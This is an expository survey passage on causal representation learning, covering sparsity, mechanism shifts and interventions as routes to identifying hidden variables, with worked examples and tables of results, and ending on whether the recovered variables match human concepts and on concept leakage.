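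Besides MCC and SHD, the paper reports a score called R, which measures how well a linear combination of all the learned variables predicts each true one. A high R with a low MCC means that the learned variables contain the information about the true ones, but mixed together. Most of the competing methods showed this pattern. On one dataset with actions, iVAE, a method that uses the actions but not sparsity, had an R of 0.94 and an MCC of 0.59. The sparse learner without its edge limit did only slightly better, with an MCC of 0.70. With the limit, its MCC rose to 0.98 and its SHD fell from 0.80 to 0.03.

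The gains shrank when the data violated sufficient influence. With actions, the limit still raised MCC from 0.62 to 0.86. With connections over time, it brought no improvement, and SlowVAE, which assumes that each variable evolves independently, scored higher, at 0.71, although its settings were chosen to maximise MCC. A dataset that broke the rule about worlds without actions still benefited from sparsity. The conditions therefore look sufficient but not strictly necessary, though the failure with connections over time shows that violating them can remove the benefit.

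Random graphs show most clearly how density matters. For the action datasets, Lachapelle and colleagues included each possible edge with a fixed probability, then computed the average number of links the rule would allow between true and learned variables. Ten links mean complete disentanglement, and a hundred mean no guarantee.

| Probability of each action edge | Links allowed by the rule | MCC without edge limit | MCC with edge limit | SHD with edge limit |
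|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.0 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 25.8 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 15.8 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 15.8 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 45.0 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

The learner recovered the variables less well on the sparsest graphs than on some denser ones. With a 10% chance of each edge, it recovered them poorly even though it found the graph almost perfectly. To keep ẑ_j out of z_i, the rule requires an action that affects z_i but not z_j. If each edge has probability p, a given action does this with probability p(1 − p), which is the same at 10% as at 90% and highest at 50%. With ten actions and a 10% chance of each edge, about a third of the variables are unaffected by every action, so nothing keeps the others out of them. The learner also has trouble finding very dense graphs. So the theory needs an environment whose variables have distinctive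 connections, which a sparse graph doesn't guarantee.

For connections over time, by contrast, the rule allowed almost complete disentanglement at densities of 10%, 20% and 40%, because every variable in those datasets depended on its own past. MCC reached 1.00 at 10% and 0.99 at 20%, but only 0.82 at 40%, where about a quarter of the possible edges were wrong. The data determined the variables at all three densities, but at 40% the training procedure often failed to find them.

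Lachapelle and colleagues also built four datasets whose graphs violated the criterion. MCC never came close to 1 on these, as the theory predicts. They therefore used another score, which measures how well each true variable can be predicted from only those learned variables that the rule allows to mix with it. At some level of sparsity, this score was nearly perfect on all four datasets, so almost all the remaining mixing was the kind the rule allows. This is good evidence for the rule itself, not just for the general usefulness of sparsity.

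In the random-graph tests, the edge limit was the true number of edges, which would not be known in practice. In other tests, Lachapelle and colleagues chose the limit with a procedure that needs no true variables and looks for settings at which separate training runs agree. This procedure found the limit with the lowest SHD on three of the four datasets that met the criterion and on three of the four that did not.

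### Sparse mixing and sparse tasks

Sparsity in the mixing function can also fix the variables, without actions or time. In their work on nonlinear ICA, Zheng, Ng and Zhang measure this sparsity by the function's derivatives and keep the old assumption that the hidden variables are independent. They require that, for each hidden variable, there is a set of observed variables that have only that hidden variable in common. The sparsest mixing function that fits the data then recovers the hidden variables up to order and a separate distortion of each. This condition closely resembles the graphical criterion, with pixels in place of actions, and Lachapelle and colleagues note that the proof reuses many of their own strategies. Moran and colleagues (2022) don't assume independence but require more of the observations, since each hidden variable needs at least two "anchor" features that depend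 only on it. Both conditions suit data such as survey answers or gene measurements, where each observed variable always measures the same thing. They suit camera images less well, because objects that can appear anywhere in the picture can affect the same pixels, as the row and column did on the grid.

A third source of sparsity is how different tasks use the variables. Lachapelle and another group of colleagues studied this in 2023, with a learner that has labels for many prediction tasks and must solve them all with linear formulas on one shared set of variables. Suppose one task depends only on where the robot is and another only on where the ball is. Each formula needs one term if the shared variables are the two positions, but two terms if they are the sum and difference of the positions. If each task uses only a few variables, and different tasks use sufficiently different combinations,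 then the shared variables that keep all the formulas shortest are the true ones, up to order and rescaling. This holds even if the hidden variables are correlated and the mechanisms that move them are dense. However, the method requires labels for the tasks, and two variables that always appear in the same tasks can stay mixed, just as two objects with the same causes and effects can in the robot scene.

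## Independent mechanisms and sparse change

The theorems so far concern an environment whose rules stay fixed while the learner watches. Changes in the rules also give evidence about which variables are the right ones.

This clue depends on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. As Schölkopf and colleagues state it, the process that generates a system's variables consists of autonomous modules that do not influence or inform one another. Changing one mechanism therefore leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one reveals nothing about the others. To make the second condition precise, they treat each mechanism as a string of bits. Two mechanisms are independent in this sense if compressing their strings together saves no space over compressing them separately.

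The variables themselves can still be strongly dependent. People put up umbrellas when it rains, but we can't learn how people respond to getting wet by studying the physics of rain.

Schölkopf and colleagues infer from this principle that few mechanisms change at once, which they call the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. The inference is plausible but not a strict deduction. Independence prevents a change in one mechanism from causing a change in another, but many unrelated changes can still happen at once, so the hypothesis also needs changes to be fairly rare. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) expect changes caused by agents to be sparse because an agent can seldom influence many high-level variables at a time.

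### One change that looks like several

Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature in the same way in both countries, but the stations stand at different heights. With invented numbers, suppose that half of one country's stations are high up, against a fifth of the other's. In both countries, 90% of high stations and 20% of low ones are cold. The same data can be described in either causal direction:

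| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| **Altitude → temperature** | | |
| Stations that are high | 50% | 20% |
| High stations that are cold | 90% | 90% |
| Low stations that are cold | 20% | 20% |
| **Temperature → altitude** | | |
| Stations that are cold | 55% | 34% |
| Cold stations that are high | 82% | 53% |
| Warm stations that are high | 11% | 3% |

In the correct direction, one number changes and the mechanism for temperature stays the same, whereas in the wrong direction all three numbers and both mechanisms change.

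A change in the physics has a similar effect. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf prove that a change in either true mechanism changes both mechanisms in the wrong direction, assuming that no effects cancel exactly. Effects would cancel if, in the first country, the share of cold stations fell to 80% among the high ones and rose to 30% among the low ones. The overall share would still be 55%, so only one mechanism would change in each direction and the comparison would be a tie. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that such ties need contrived tuning. In its example of an experiment with a child and a light barrier, simple actions such as replacing the child or moving the barrier are unlikely to produce the match that a tie requires.

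### Scoring a direction by speed of adaptation

Bengio and colleagues turned this asymmetry into a training signal. They took two variables, A and B, each with N possible values, where A causes B. They trained one model with the arrow from A to B and another with the arrow reversed. After plenty of training data, both predicted equally well. They then changed the distribution of A and let both models adapt to new examples.

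The correct model has to relearn only the distribution of A, which has N − 1 free parameters, while the reversed model has to relearn all N² − 1 of its parameters. For N = 10, these counts are 9 and 99. Over 10,000 runs, the correct model typically adapted faster, and the gap was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples. Because the two models became equally good again with enough data, many short episodes distinguish them better than one long episode.

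To learn the direction, Bengio and colleagues minimised

R = −log[σ(γ) L(A→B) + (1 − σ(γ)) L(B→A)]

where σ(γ) is the current belief, between 0 and 1, that A causes B. Each L is the probability that a model gave to the new examples while adapting to them. Lowering R shifts belief towards the model that adapts faster. Starting from 0.5, the belief in the correct direction reached 1 within 500 episodes.

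The parameter count doesn't fully explain this result. In *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020), Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues point out that the standard guarantees for gradient descent depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many there are. They prove that after a change to the cause, the squared distance is at least N times larger for the reversed model. After a change to the effect, either model can be closer to its target. In one set of experiments with 20 values, the reversed model consistently adapted faster after such changes. Its lead was smaller than the correct model's lead after changes to the cause, so an even mix of both kinds still favoured the correct direction. But when they sampled the distributions in a way that removed statistical hints about the direction, large errors after changes to the effect obscured the signal.

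Only one true mechanism changes in either case, so these results show a problem with using adaptation speed to measure sparse change rather than with sparse change itself. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) drops the adaptation step and compares how well the models generalise to the new data, which requires less computation. It still assumes that the mechanism from cause to effect stays the same.

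### Counting shifts across environments

Perry and colleagues count the changes directly. Their Mechanism Shift Score takes a candidate graph G and compares every pair of environments, e and e′:

MSS(G) = Σ_j Σ_{e<e′} 1[P^e(X_j | parents of X_j in G) ≠ P^{e′}(X_j | parents of X_j in G)]

The bracket contributes 1 if the mechanism differs between the two environments and 0 otherwise. No graph scores lower than the true one, though others may tie with it. More environments make ties less likely. If every mechanism has probability ρ of differing between two environments, the probability that a tie remains among M candidate graphs is at most

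M(1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋

where n is the number of environments. Three variables with an edge between every pair give six graphs that data from a single environment cannot distinguish. For ρ = 0.5, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of a unique answer with 34 environments. For ρ = 0.1 it takes 102, and for ρ = 0.9 it also takes 102. Very frequent change is as unhelpful as very rare change, because a comparison is informative only when one mechanism changes and a neighbouring one does not.

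Comparing environments in pairs matters for the same reason. When data from many environments are pooled, nearly every mechanism has changed in at least one of them, so everything appears to shift. In simulations with perfect statistical tests, the pairwise method recovered the whole graph as environments were added, while the pooled method learned no more edge directions than a single environment would have revealed.

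Perry and colleagues also applied the score to measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions. They started from the accepted network with its undetermined arrow directions removed, and a single graph had the lowest score. Most of its arrows matched the accepted network, and the mismatches were in places where the literature is unclear or reports feedback loops. This result is encouraging, but biologists had already chosen the 11 variables. Perry and colleagues concede that sparse change is hard to verify and is "a *hypothesis* regarding causal systems, not a fact".

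### Independence without sparse change

In some cases, independence is enough to identify causal structure even when every mechanism changes. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, by Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, builds on an earlier theorem by Guo and others about exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. The weather stations within one country are an example. Each country has one hidden parameter, θ, for its mix of altitudes and another, ψ, for how altitude sets temperature. The principle of independent mechanisms then means that θ and ψ are statistically independent across countries.

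This has a testable consequence. Suppose we know the altitudes of the first few stations in a country and want to guess the altitude of the next. Knowing their temperatures as well doesn't help, because the temperatures reflect only those altitudes and ψ, and ψ gives no information about θ. The same rule generally fails in the reverse direction. When we guess the next station's temperature from earlier temperatures, knowing the earlier altitudes does help. This test can reveal the causal direction even if every country differs from every other in both respects, in which case counting shifts would always give a tie.

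Reizinger and colleagues show that variation in either the cause's distribution or the mechanism is enough to determine the causal direction between two observed variables, again assuming no exact cancellations. If neither varies, the direction is undetermined. They also show that several methods for finding hidden variables need the same kind of variation. One is time-contrastive learning, a form of nonlinear ICA that uses differences between segments of a recording. For this method, they prove that the same observations can come from either varying sources under a fixed mixing function or fixed sources under a varying mixing function.

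### Mechanisms that change together

Design and evolution both produce mechanisms that carry information about one another. A car with a powerful engine usually has strong brakes, because the same engineers chose both. A mechanic can still replace the brakes without altering the engine, so the mechanisms are independent in the sense that changing one doesn't change the other, even though knowing one helps predict the other. A learner that compares a car before and after each repair sees sparse changes, but if it compares small cars with lorries, it sees everything change together, and neither the shift count nor the test on exchangeable data works.

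Games have the same problem, since a harder level may bring faster enemies, less ammunition and weaker armour at once. One remedy is to add a variable for difficulty, so that a new level changes only that variable's mechanism. People would recognise the concept, but including it adds an edge from difficulty to each variable it affects. The preference for few changes and the preference for few edges then favour different models.

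How often changes are sparse also depends on the level of description. Perry and colleagues suggest that the microscopic laws of physics never change, while a model with very few variables leaves out so many causes that all its mechanisms change whenever conditions change. They expect sparse changes somewhere between these extremes. This fits the hope that everyday concepts are at the right level, but it is a conjecture and doesn't specify which level a learner should use.

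### Building the modules into the network

Another approach is to give the network separate modules and hope that each one learns a mechanism. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) divides a network with memory into several modules, each with its own memory and rules for updating it. At every step the modules compete for the input, and only the few most relevant to it update their memories. Those few can then read from any of the other modules.

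This helped most when conditions changed after training. In one task, the network had to remember a short sequence through a blank period and then repeat it. Goyal and colleagues trained networks with blank periods of 50 steps and tested them with 200. Their modular network made no errors, while LSTMs, a standard kind of network with memory, failed badly. In a second task, networks had to recognise handwritten digits from a stream of pixels, at higher resolutions than in training. At 19 by 19 pixels, the modular network reached 73% accuracy with four of its six modules active, compared with 52% for the better LSTM. With five modules active it reached only 43%, so the benefit depended heavily on how many modules were active.

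The modular network also predicted bouncing balls better than an LSTM when the number of balls changed. This result does not show that each ball had its own module, and that may not be the right arrangement, because balls have separate positions but obey the same laws, while each module in this design has both its own memory and its own rules. *Object Files and Schemata* (2020) therefore separates memory from rules. It uses one active module for each object's state, and each module selects from a shared set of rules.

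In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested directly whether modules come to match the true mechanisms. They trained about 20,000 models on artificial data that followed between 2 and 32 known rules. In the simplest version, each example had two numbers and a label indicating which weighted sum of them to compute. The modular networks had exactly one module per rule and unlimited data.

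When the experimenters assigned each rule to its own module, the networks performed best and learned faster. When the networks had to learn the assignment themselves, they often used one module for several rules and left other modules idle, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. Showing only the rule label to the part that chose the module helped only slightly. The networks that learned the assignment beat ordinary ones, but often by a small margin. Training therefore failed to find a division into modules that would have improved performance.

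Restricting the connections between modules may help them specialise. The survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023) describes an experiment in which sparse connections between two modules had this effect. A network may also have functional parts that do not follow its built-in boundaries. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for such parts in networks whose individual neurons respond to mixtures of features. It tests each proposed division by disabling one part and measuring how much this damages that part's function and other functions.

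### When the variables are unknown

The results on causal direction and shift counts compare graphs over a fixed list of variables. A learner that starts from pixels also has to choose the variables, and counting changed mechanisms is a less reliable guide to that choice. On the grid, the count favours column and row over the diagonal coordinates, since swapping the left and right buttons changes only the column mechanism but changes both diagonal ones. But the count can't rule out using the cell number as the only variable, which has a single mechanism. If a new level swaps left with right and up with down, two mechanisms change for column and row, and one changes for the cell number.

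Bengio and colleagues tried to learn the variables together with the causal direction. They mixed A and B with a 45-degree rotation and had the learner adjust one number, the angle of a second rotation meant to undo the first. The angle converged to one of the two correct answers. They describe this as the simplest possible encoder, and it is far simpler than one that processes images.

Theorems for realistic mixing functions need further assumptions, often including a separate intervention on each hidden variable. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, allow several mechanisms to shift at once without telling the learner which. The learner can recover the whole causal graph if the mixing function is smooth and invertible, the noise has a suitable form, such as additive Gaussian, and there are enough sufficiently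 different environments. It cannot always recover the variables, because a learned variable may still contain any parent of the true variable that is also a parent of all the true variable's children.

In the weather example, temperature has no children, so this condition holds automatically for altitude. The learner can isolate altitude, but its second variable may be any mixture of temperature and altitude that determines temperature once altitude is known. One such mixture is temperature corrected to sea level, which meteorologists obtain by adding about 6.5 °C for each kilometre of height. A change in the stations' altitudes or in the physics alters one mechanism whether the learner uses the corrected temperature or the thermometer reading, so the number of changes gives no reason to prefer the reading. If the correction were exact in every country, the corrected temperature would not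 depend on altitude, and a learner that prefers fewer edges would choose it over the reading.

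## What interventions add

The learner could not rule out the corrected temperature as an alternative to the thermometer reading because the changes between countries altered the effect of altitude without removing it. Suppose someone instead encloses every thermometer in a box with a thermostat and sets each thermostat at random. The reading no longer depends on altitude, but the corrected temperature now rises with altitude because it still includes the altitude correction. If the learner knows that the experiment has cut some variable off from its causes, it can reject the corrected temperature, which still depends on altitude.

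Several causal graphs can fit the same observational data equally well, even when the variables are known. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives the example of a chain with Gaussian noise in which X affects Y and Y affects W. The same data fit a graph in which Y affects both X and W, and another in which the whole chain runs backwards. If someone changes X, W changes in the original chain but not in the other two graphs.

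When the variables are hidden, many more models fit the data equally well. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out that one can always replace the variables with the independent noise terms that generate them, and build the variables' effects on one another into the mixing function. The resulting model fits the data perfectly and its graph has no edges, so a method that prefers few edges would choose it. The theorems on sparse graphs over time avoid this problem by ruling out effects within a time step, and interventions offer another way to avoid it.

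### Kinds of intervention

A perfect intervention removes a variable's dependence on its causes, though the new value can still be random, as with the randomly set thermostats. A do-intervention is the special case that fixes the variable at one value, like pinning the player to column 3. A soft intervention, like the slippery floor on the grid, leaves some dependence on the causes. The weakest kind of soft intervention changes only the noise, as when less precise thermometers replace the original ones.

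A single-node intervention changes one mechanism, and a multi-node intervention changes several at once. If the targets are unknown, the learner knows that its data sets come from different conditions but not which mechanisms differ between them. Most of the theorems below also use unpaired data, in which each condition has its own separate set of observations. Paired data show the same situation before and after a change, which makes them much more informative but also much harder to obtain.

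### The linear case with two hidden variables

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example that is small enough to work by hand. A hidden cause c affects a hidden variable e, and two sensors record mixtures of them:

c = noise₁
e = −c + noise₂
X₁ = 2c − 2e
X₂ = −c + 2e

The two noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The rival description keeps c and replaces e with e* = e + c, which equals noise₂ and is therefore independent of c. The sensors are then X₁ = 4c − 2e* and X₂ = −3c + 2e*. Under either description, X₁ has variance 20, X₂ has variance 13, and their covariance is −16.

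An intervention on c alone does not distinguish between the two descriptions, but it does reveal c. If the variance of c falls to 1/4, the sensors have variances of 8 and 6.25 and a covariance of −7 under both descriptions. Apart from constants, the logarithm of the probability density is −½[c² + (e + c)²] before the change and −½[4c² + (e + c)²] after it. The difference is −1.5c², which depends on the sensors only through their sum, since c = X₁ + X₂. A learner can estimate this difference from the two sets of data and recover c up to its scale.

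Suppose a perfect intervention replaces e with fresh noise of variance 1. This makes e independent of c, so e* = e + c now depends on c. The rival had no edge from c to e*, and one would have to be added to explain this dependence. A perfect intervention only removes edges, so the rival fails. The learner can also find e directly. In the new data, the only combination of the sensors that is uncorrelated with c is X₁ + 2X₂ = 2e, or a multiple of it. The same combination correlates with c in the original data, so there is an edge between c and e.

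The direction of the edge follows from the densities. The intervention on e changes the log density by −½[e² − (e + c)²], which involves two combinations of the sensors, whereas the intervention on c involved only one. Squires and colleagues prove that, in general, the change involves one combination if the target has no causes and two if it has any.

A soft intervention on e would leave much of the tie in place. If it only halved the effect of c, then e + kc would explain the data as well as e for almost any number k. The learner could infer that c comes before e, but could not distinguish e from these mixtures of e and c.

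Squires and colleagues prove that, for any number of hidden variables, ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each variable determine the variables and the graph, up to order and scale. The learner doesn't need to know which variable each intervention targets, and can work out the number of variables from the data. The graph may have any number of edges, and the theorem's only sparsity assumption is that each intervention changes one mechanism.

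In the worst case, all d interventions are necessary. If no intervention targets one of the variables, then in some systems a rival model fits all the data, as in the example when only c changes. When the variables are visible, d − 1 interventions are enough, so hidden variables require one more. With soft interventions, the data determine only which variables are ancestors of which.

These guarantees assume unlimited data, and weak effects can require a lot of it. Squires and colleagues fitted their method to measurements of 90,000 lung cancer cells, then used the fitted model to simulate new data with known answers. The effects were weaker than in their artificial tests, so they used between one million and 100 million simulated cells, and the method recovered the model.

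*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the result to systems with more hidden variables than sensors. One perfect intervention per variable is still enough if the noise is not Gaussian, but variances and covariances no longer provide enough information, so the method has to use higher-order cumulants, which capture finer features of the distribution.

### Nonlinear mixing

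Images are not linear mixtures of the variables a person would name. In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) allow the mixing function to be a polynomial. Their example is an image of two balls, whose four coordinates are the hidden variables. If the learner also uses a polynomial of the same degree, each variable it learns must be a linear mixture of the true ones, plus a shift. A quadratic relation between the learned and true variables, for instance, would produce terms of too high a degree.

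A do-intervention then removes the mixture. Suppose one ball is held at a fixed height while the other coordinates vary, and the learner is trained to keep one of its outputs constant across those images. If that output depended on any of the other coordinates, it would vary with them. So it must be the height of that ball, up to shift and scale. This argument needs no assumption about the causal graph, which may contain cycles. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that data without interventions suffice if the range of each variable doesn't depend on the others, as when each ball can be anywhere in a box.

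The main limitation of this guarantee is that it assumes a polynomial mixing function. For a general smooth mixing function, each variable needs many do-interventions at different values, and the guarantee becomes approximate.

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth, invertible mixing function and instead restricts the hidden variables to linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise. It compares densities as in the two-sensor example. Subtracting one log density from the other cancels the stretching factor, which also cancels in the proofs for sparse graphs. The difference is still −1.5c², but c is now an unknown nonlinear function of the image. One perfect intervention per variable, with unknown targets, again determines everything up to order and scale. Soft interventions again determine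 only the ancestors, provided the interventions change more than the noise.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues require the mixing function only to be smooth and invertible, and they don't restrict the form of the mechanisms. For two hidden variables, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each are enough to identify the variables up to their order and a separate distortion of each, unless the old and new mechanisms happen to match in a finely tuned way. More interventions can't remove these distortions, because the mixing function can always undo them.

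For more variables, their theorem needs two different perfect interventions on each one, and the learner must know which two datasets share a target. Von Kügelgen and colleagues still describe the targets as unknown, but Ng and colleagues later proved that, for single-node interventions, knowing which datasets share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to relabelling. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjectured that one intervention per variable would be enough. The difficulty is that a learner can match interventions to the wrong variables in n! − 1 ways, which is 119 for five variables.

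### Before-and-after pairs and an agent's actions

A learner that watches someone act can sometimes compare the scene just before an action with the scene just after it. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, study an idealised version in which a perfect intervention targets at most one variable and all the other noise stays the same. With n variables, the before-and-after pairs for each target form a surface of n + 1 dimensions, n for the starting state and one for the target's new value. Each target has its own surface, so the learner can sort the pairs by target even though nobody has labelled them.

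The variables are then determined except for their order and a separate distortion of each one. Brehmer and colleagues illustrate the remaining ambiguity with a row of stones that can knock each other over. Recording whether each stone is standing, counting from the front, is equivalent to recording whether each has fallen, counting from the back.

Real videos don't meet these conditions exactly, because other things change between frames. Brehmer and colleagues also found that their method was reliable only up to about ten variables, and that it worked poorly with lights that were either on or off instead of varying continuously.

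CITRIS (Lippe et al., 2022) uses time series in which each intervention is labeled with its target, and assumes that effects take time to appear. Its successor, BISCUIT, treats an agent's actions as the interventions and replaces the target labels with binary interaction variables. This suits a learned agent better, because a robot that bumps into a table doesn't receive labels for the variables it changed.

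### Fewer experiments, softer changes and discrete variables

Running one experiment per variable takes a lot of work when there are hundreds of variables. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, prove that the number of experiments need only grow with the logarithm of the number of variables if each experiment can change several variables at once. In their setting, the mechanisms and mixing are linear, and an intervention sets its targets to a constant.

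Six variables, A to F, need only four experiments, each of which clamps three variables:

| Experiment | Clamped | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | D, E, F |
| 2 | A, D, E | B, C, F |
| 3 | B, D, F | A, C, E |
| 4 | C, E, F | A, B, D |

Only A is free in both experiments 3 and 4, so the learner can find A's direction by looking for the one direction in which the sensor readings vary in both datasets. It can find every other variable's direction the same way, from that variable's own pair of experiments. The learner doesn't need to see the table, because it can reconstruct it from the number of directions that different experiments share. Ten experiments can separate up to 252 variables this way. Even with visible variables and known targets, the number of experiments has to grow at least logarithmically with the number of variables, so there is little room for improvement.

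The learner also needs data collected without clamping, under two conditions that change the variables' noise in different proportions. These data determine the causal graph once the variables are known.

Lee and colleagues also calculate how much data the method needs. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error in the mixing function shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Under an earlier bound by Acartürk and others, for single-node interventions, the error shrinks with the fourth root, so halving it takes sixteen times as much. To find the right graph, the learner needs about four times as much data whenever the number of variables doubles or the weakest edge becomes half as strong. These guarantees are unusually concrete for this field, but they apply to a model without measurement noise, in which clamped variables do not vary.

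The theorem by Ng and colleagues for unlabelled changes to several mechanisms also allows soft interventions, but it requires a greater variety of environments. Even for two variables joined by one edge, it requires at least eight environments, compared with three in the theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues.

In some cases no intervention is necessary. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, consider hidden variables that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a student has mastered a skill. Each observation depends on only a few of them, as when a test question involves two skills out of ten. Binary variables can't be stretched in endless ways as continuous ones can. Under suitable conditions on which questions depend on which skills, ordinary data determine the skills and the graph for almost all parameter values. The estimation procedure has a weaker guarantee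 and may leave some arrows without a direction, as in Ni's chain. The sparsity is in the mixing function, so the result suits tests and questionnaires better than camera images.

| Result | Hidden variables and mixing | Data required | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear mechanisms and mixing | Ordinary data, one perfect intervention per variable | Order and scale |
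| Ahuja and colleagues | Any causal graph, polynomial mixing | Ordinary data, one do-intervention per variable | Order, shift and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear Gaussian mechanisms, smooth mixing | Ordinary data, one perfect intervention per variable | Order and scale |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | General mechanisms, smooth mixing | Ordinary data, one perfect intervention per variable | Order and separate distortions |
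| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | General mechanisms, smooth mixing | Two perfect interventions per variable, known to share a target | Order and separate distortions |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Continuous variables, smooth mechanisms and mixing | Before-and-after pairs, perfect interventions on every variable | Order and separate distortions |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear mechanisms and mixing | A logarithmic number of multi-node clamps, unclamped data under two noise conditions | Order and scale |
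| Ng and colleagues | Additive Gaussian noise, smooth mixing | Many varied environments, soft and multi-node changes allowed | Order, distortions and mixing with some parents |
| Zhang and colleagues | Binary variables, sparse mixing | Ordinary data | Order |

### Whether the experimenter supplies the concepts

All the interventional theorems assume that the changes act on the true variables, which leaves open what makes those variables the true ones. In the two-sensor example, the learner finds c and e if a device randomises e and leaves c alone. If the device instead randomises e* = e + c and leaves c alone, the learner finds c and e* by the same theorem, even though the sensors and the undisturbed system are the same. If people build devices to act on things they already have names for, then the human concepts came from the people and the learner only recovered them.

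Philosophers of science have a version of this problem. In *Green and grue causal variables* (2016), Eberhardt starts from Spirtes's result that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is the correct one. ("Grue" is Nelson Goodman's invented colour, which applies to green things before a certain date and blue things after it.) Eberhardt extends the result to linear systems and asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help to choose between such sets. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (2022) ties the choice to a purpose by counting an intervention as well defined only if it is suitable for identifying a well-defined effect of interest.

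Some interventions in the technical literature presuppose human concepts. Ahuja and colleagues count selecting images with the same background colour as a do-intervention, and whoever selects the images already has the concept of background colour. Lee and colleagues list "concept edits" to images among their examples. In simulated tests, the researchers write the variables into the program and then intervene on them, so a high score shows that the method can find variables someone put there.

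Unknown-target results answer part of the objection. In the theorems of Squires, Buchholz and Lee and their colleagues, the learner isn't told what an intervention changed, or even which interventions share a target, so the concepts don't enter through labels. They can still enter through the choice of experiments, and a learner that receives only the results cannot detect this. Squires and colleagues suggest drugs that each disrupt a single mechanism in a cell. Their method can test whether a change has the statistical pattern of a single-node intervention, but a device acting on e* would pass that test as easily as one acting on e.

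A better reply is that interventions need not come from people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the modern notion of an intervention as a suitably external causal process with no essential connection to human action. A mutation can disable one gene, and a rockfall can block one road. If such events regularly change one thing and leave the rest alone, the variables they pick out reflect which parts of the world can change separately, whatever people call them. This makes the variables less arbitrary, but it also removes the reason to expect people to recognise them. A biologist may have no name yet for the mechanism that a mutation disables.

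An agent's own actions raise the same issue, because someone chose which actions are available, even though nobody chooses each action to teach the agent a concept. On the grid, the buttons move the player along a row or a column. If they moved the player diagonally, each button would change only one of the diagonal coordinates x + y and x − y, at least away from the walls, and these would be the natural variables for the agent. A robot arm's motors turn its joints, so its commands single out the joint angles. People usually describe an arm by the position of its hand, but most joints move the hand in several directions at once.

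Actions that an agent takes for its own ends are also worse experiments. If it opens a door only when an enemy is near, the state of the door still depends on the enemy, so the action isn't a perfect intervention. Some random exploration helps because it breaks this dependence. Most of the theorems also need a change to every variable, which is harder to get because an agent has little reason to touch things that don't affect its reward. When only some variables are changed, the do-intervention theorem still identifies each one that the agent holds fixed while the others vary, though the rest may stay mixed. An agent that often holds a door shut could therefore learn a separate variable for the door, while the variables for furniture it never touches stay mixed.

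## What makes a recovered variable a human concept

The identifiability theorems guarantee recovery of the variables of an assumed true model, but their proofs don't refer to people. We still need a definition of when such a variable matches a human concept, and a reason to expect that it will.

### Matching by transferring names

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define a match through a kind of game. A person has a knob for each of their own concepts, such as the colour and size of an object in a picture, and watches the machine's variables while turning the knobs. If the colour knob moves one variable in a way the person can follow, the person can call that variable "colour". Formally, the machine's variables are aligned with the human concepts H if each has the form

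M_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j)

where π(j) is the concept that variable j matches and N_j is independent noise. Variable j must not respond to any other concept while its own stays fixed. On average over the noise, it must also always rise or always fall as its concept rises. Several variables may match the same concept, such as temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

Marconato and colleagues prove that responding to only one concept is equivalent to disentanglement, so alignment is the stricter standard. On the grid, a variable with the values 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 in columns 1 to 5 is disentangled, but it jumps up and down as the column number increases. For continuous variables the difference is small. A smooth, invertible function of one real number always rises or always falls, so the separate distortions that many of the theorems allow are harmless here.

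The bigger difference is that H is specific to a particular person. The biological processes that ripen an apple cause its appearance, but most people can't name them and judge ripeness by redness instead. A doctor may need an explanation to include the word "intraepithelial", but that explanation would mean nothing to the patient. A learner could therefore recover every factor that generates its data and still be unaligned with the people who read its output.

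### Concept leakage

Alignment can fail even when a variable has the right name. In concept leakage, variables that are supposed to stand for certain concepts also carry information about something else. Marconato and colleagues describe a test with pictures of simple white shapes. An encoder learns shape and size from fully labelled pictures in which the object is always in the centre. The experimenters then freeze the encoder, move the objects towards two opposite corners, and try to predict the corner from the shape and size variables alone. If the predictions are better than chance, those variables also carry information about position.

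Leakage here is the average log-likelihood of the best predictor with access to the named variables, minus that of the best predictor without access. Aligned variables have zero leakage. Suppose the two corners are equally common and the best predictor with access is right 75% of the time, always with 75% confidence. The leakage is then about 0.19 bits out of a possible 1.

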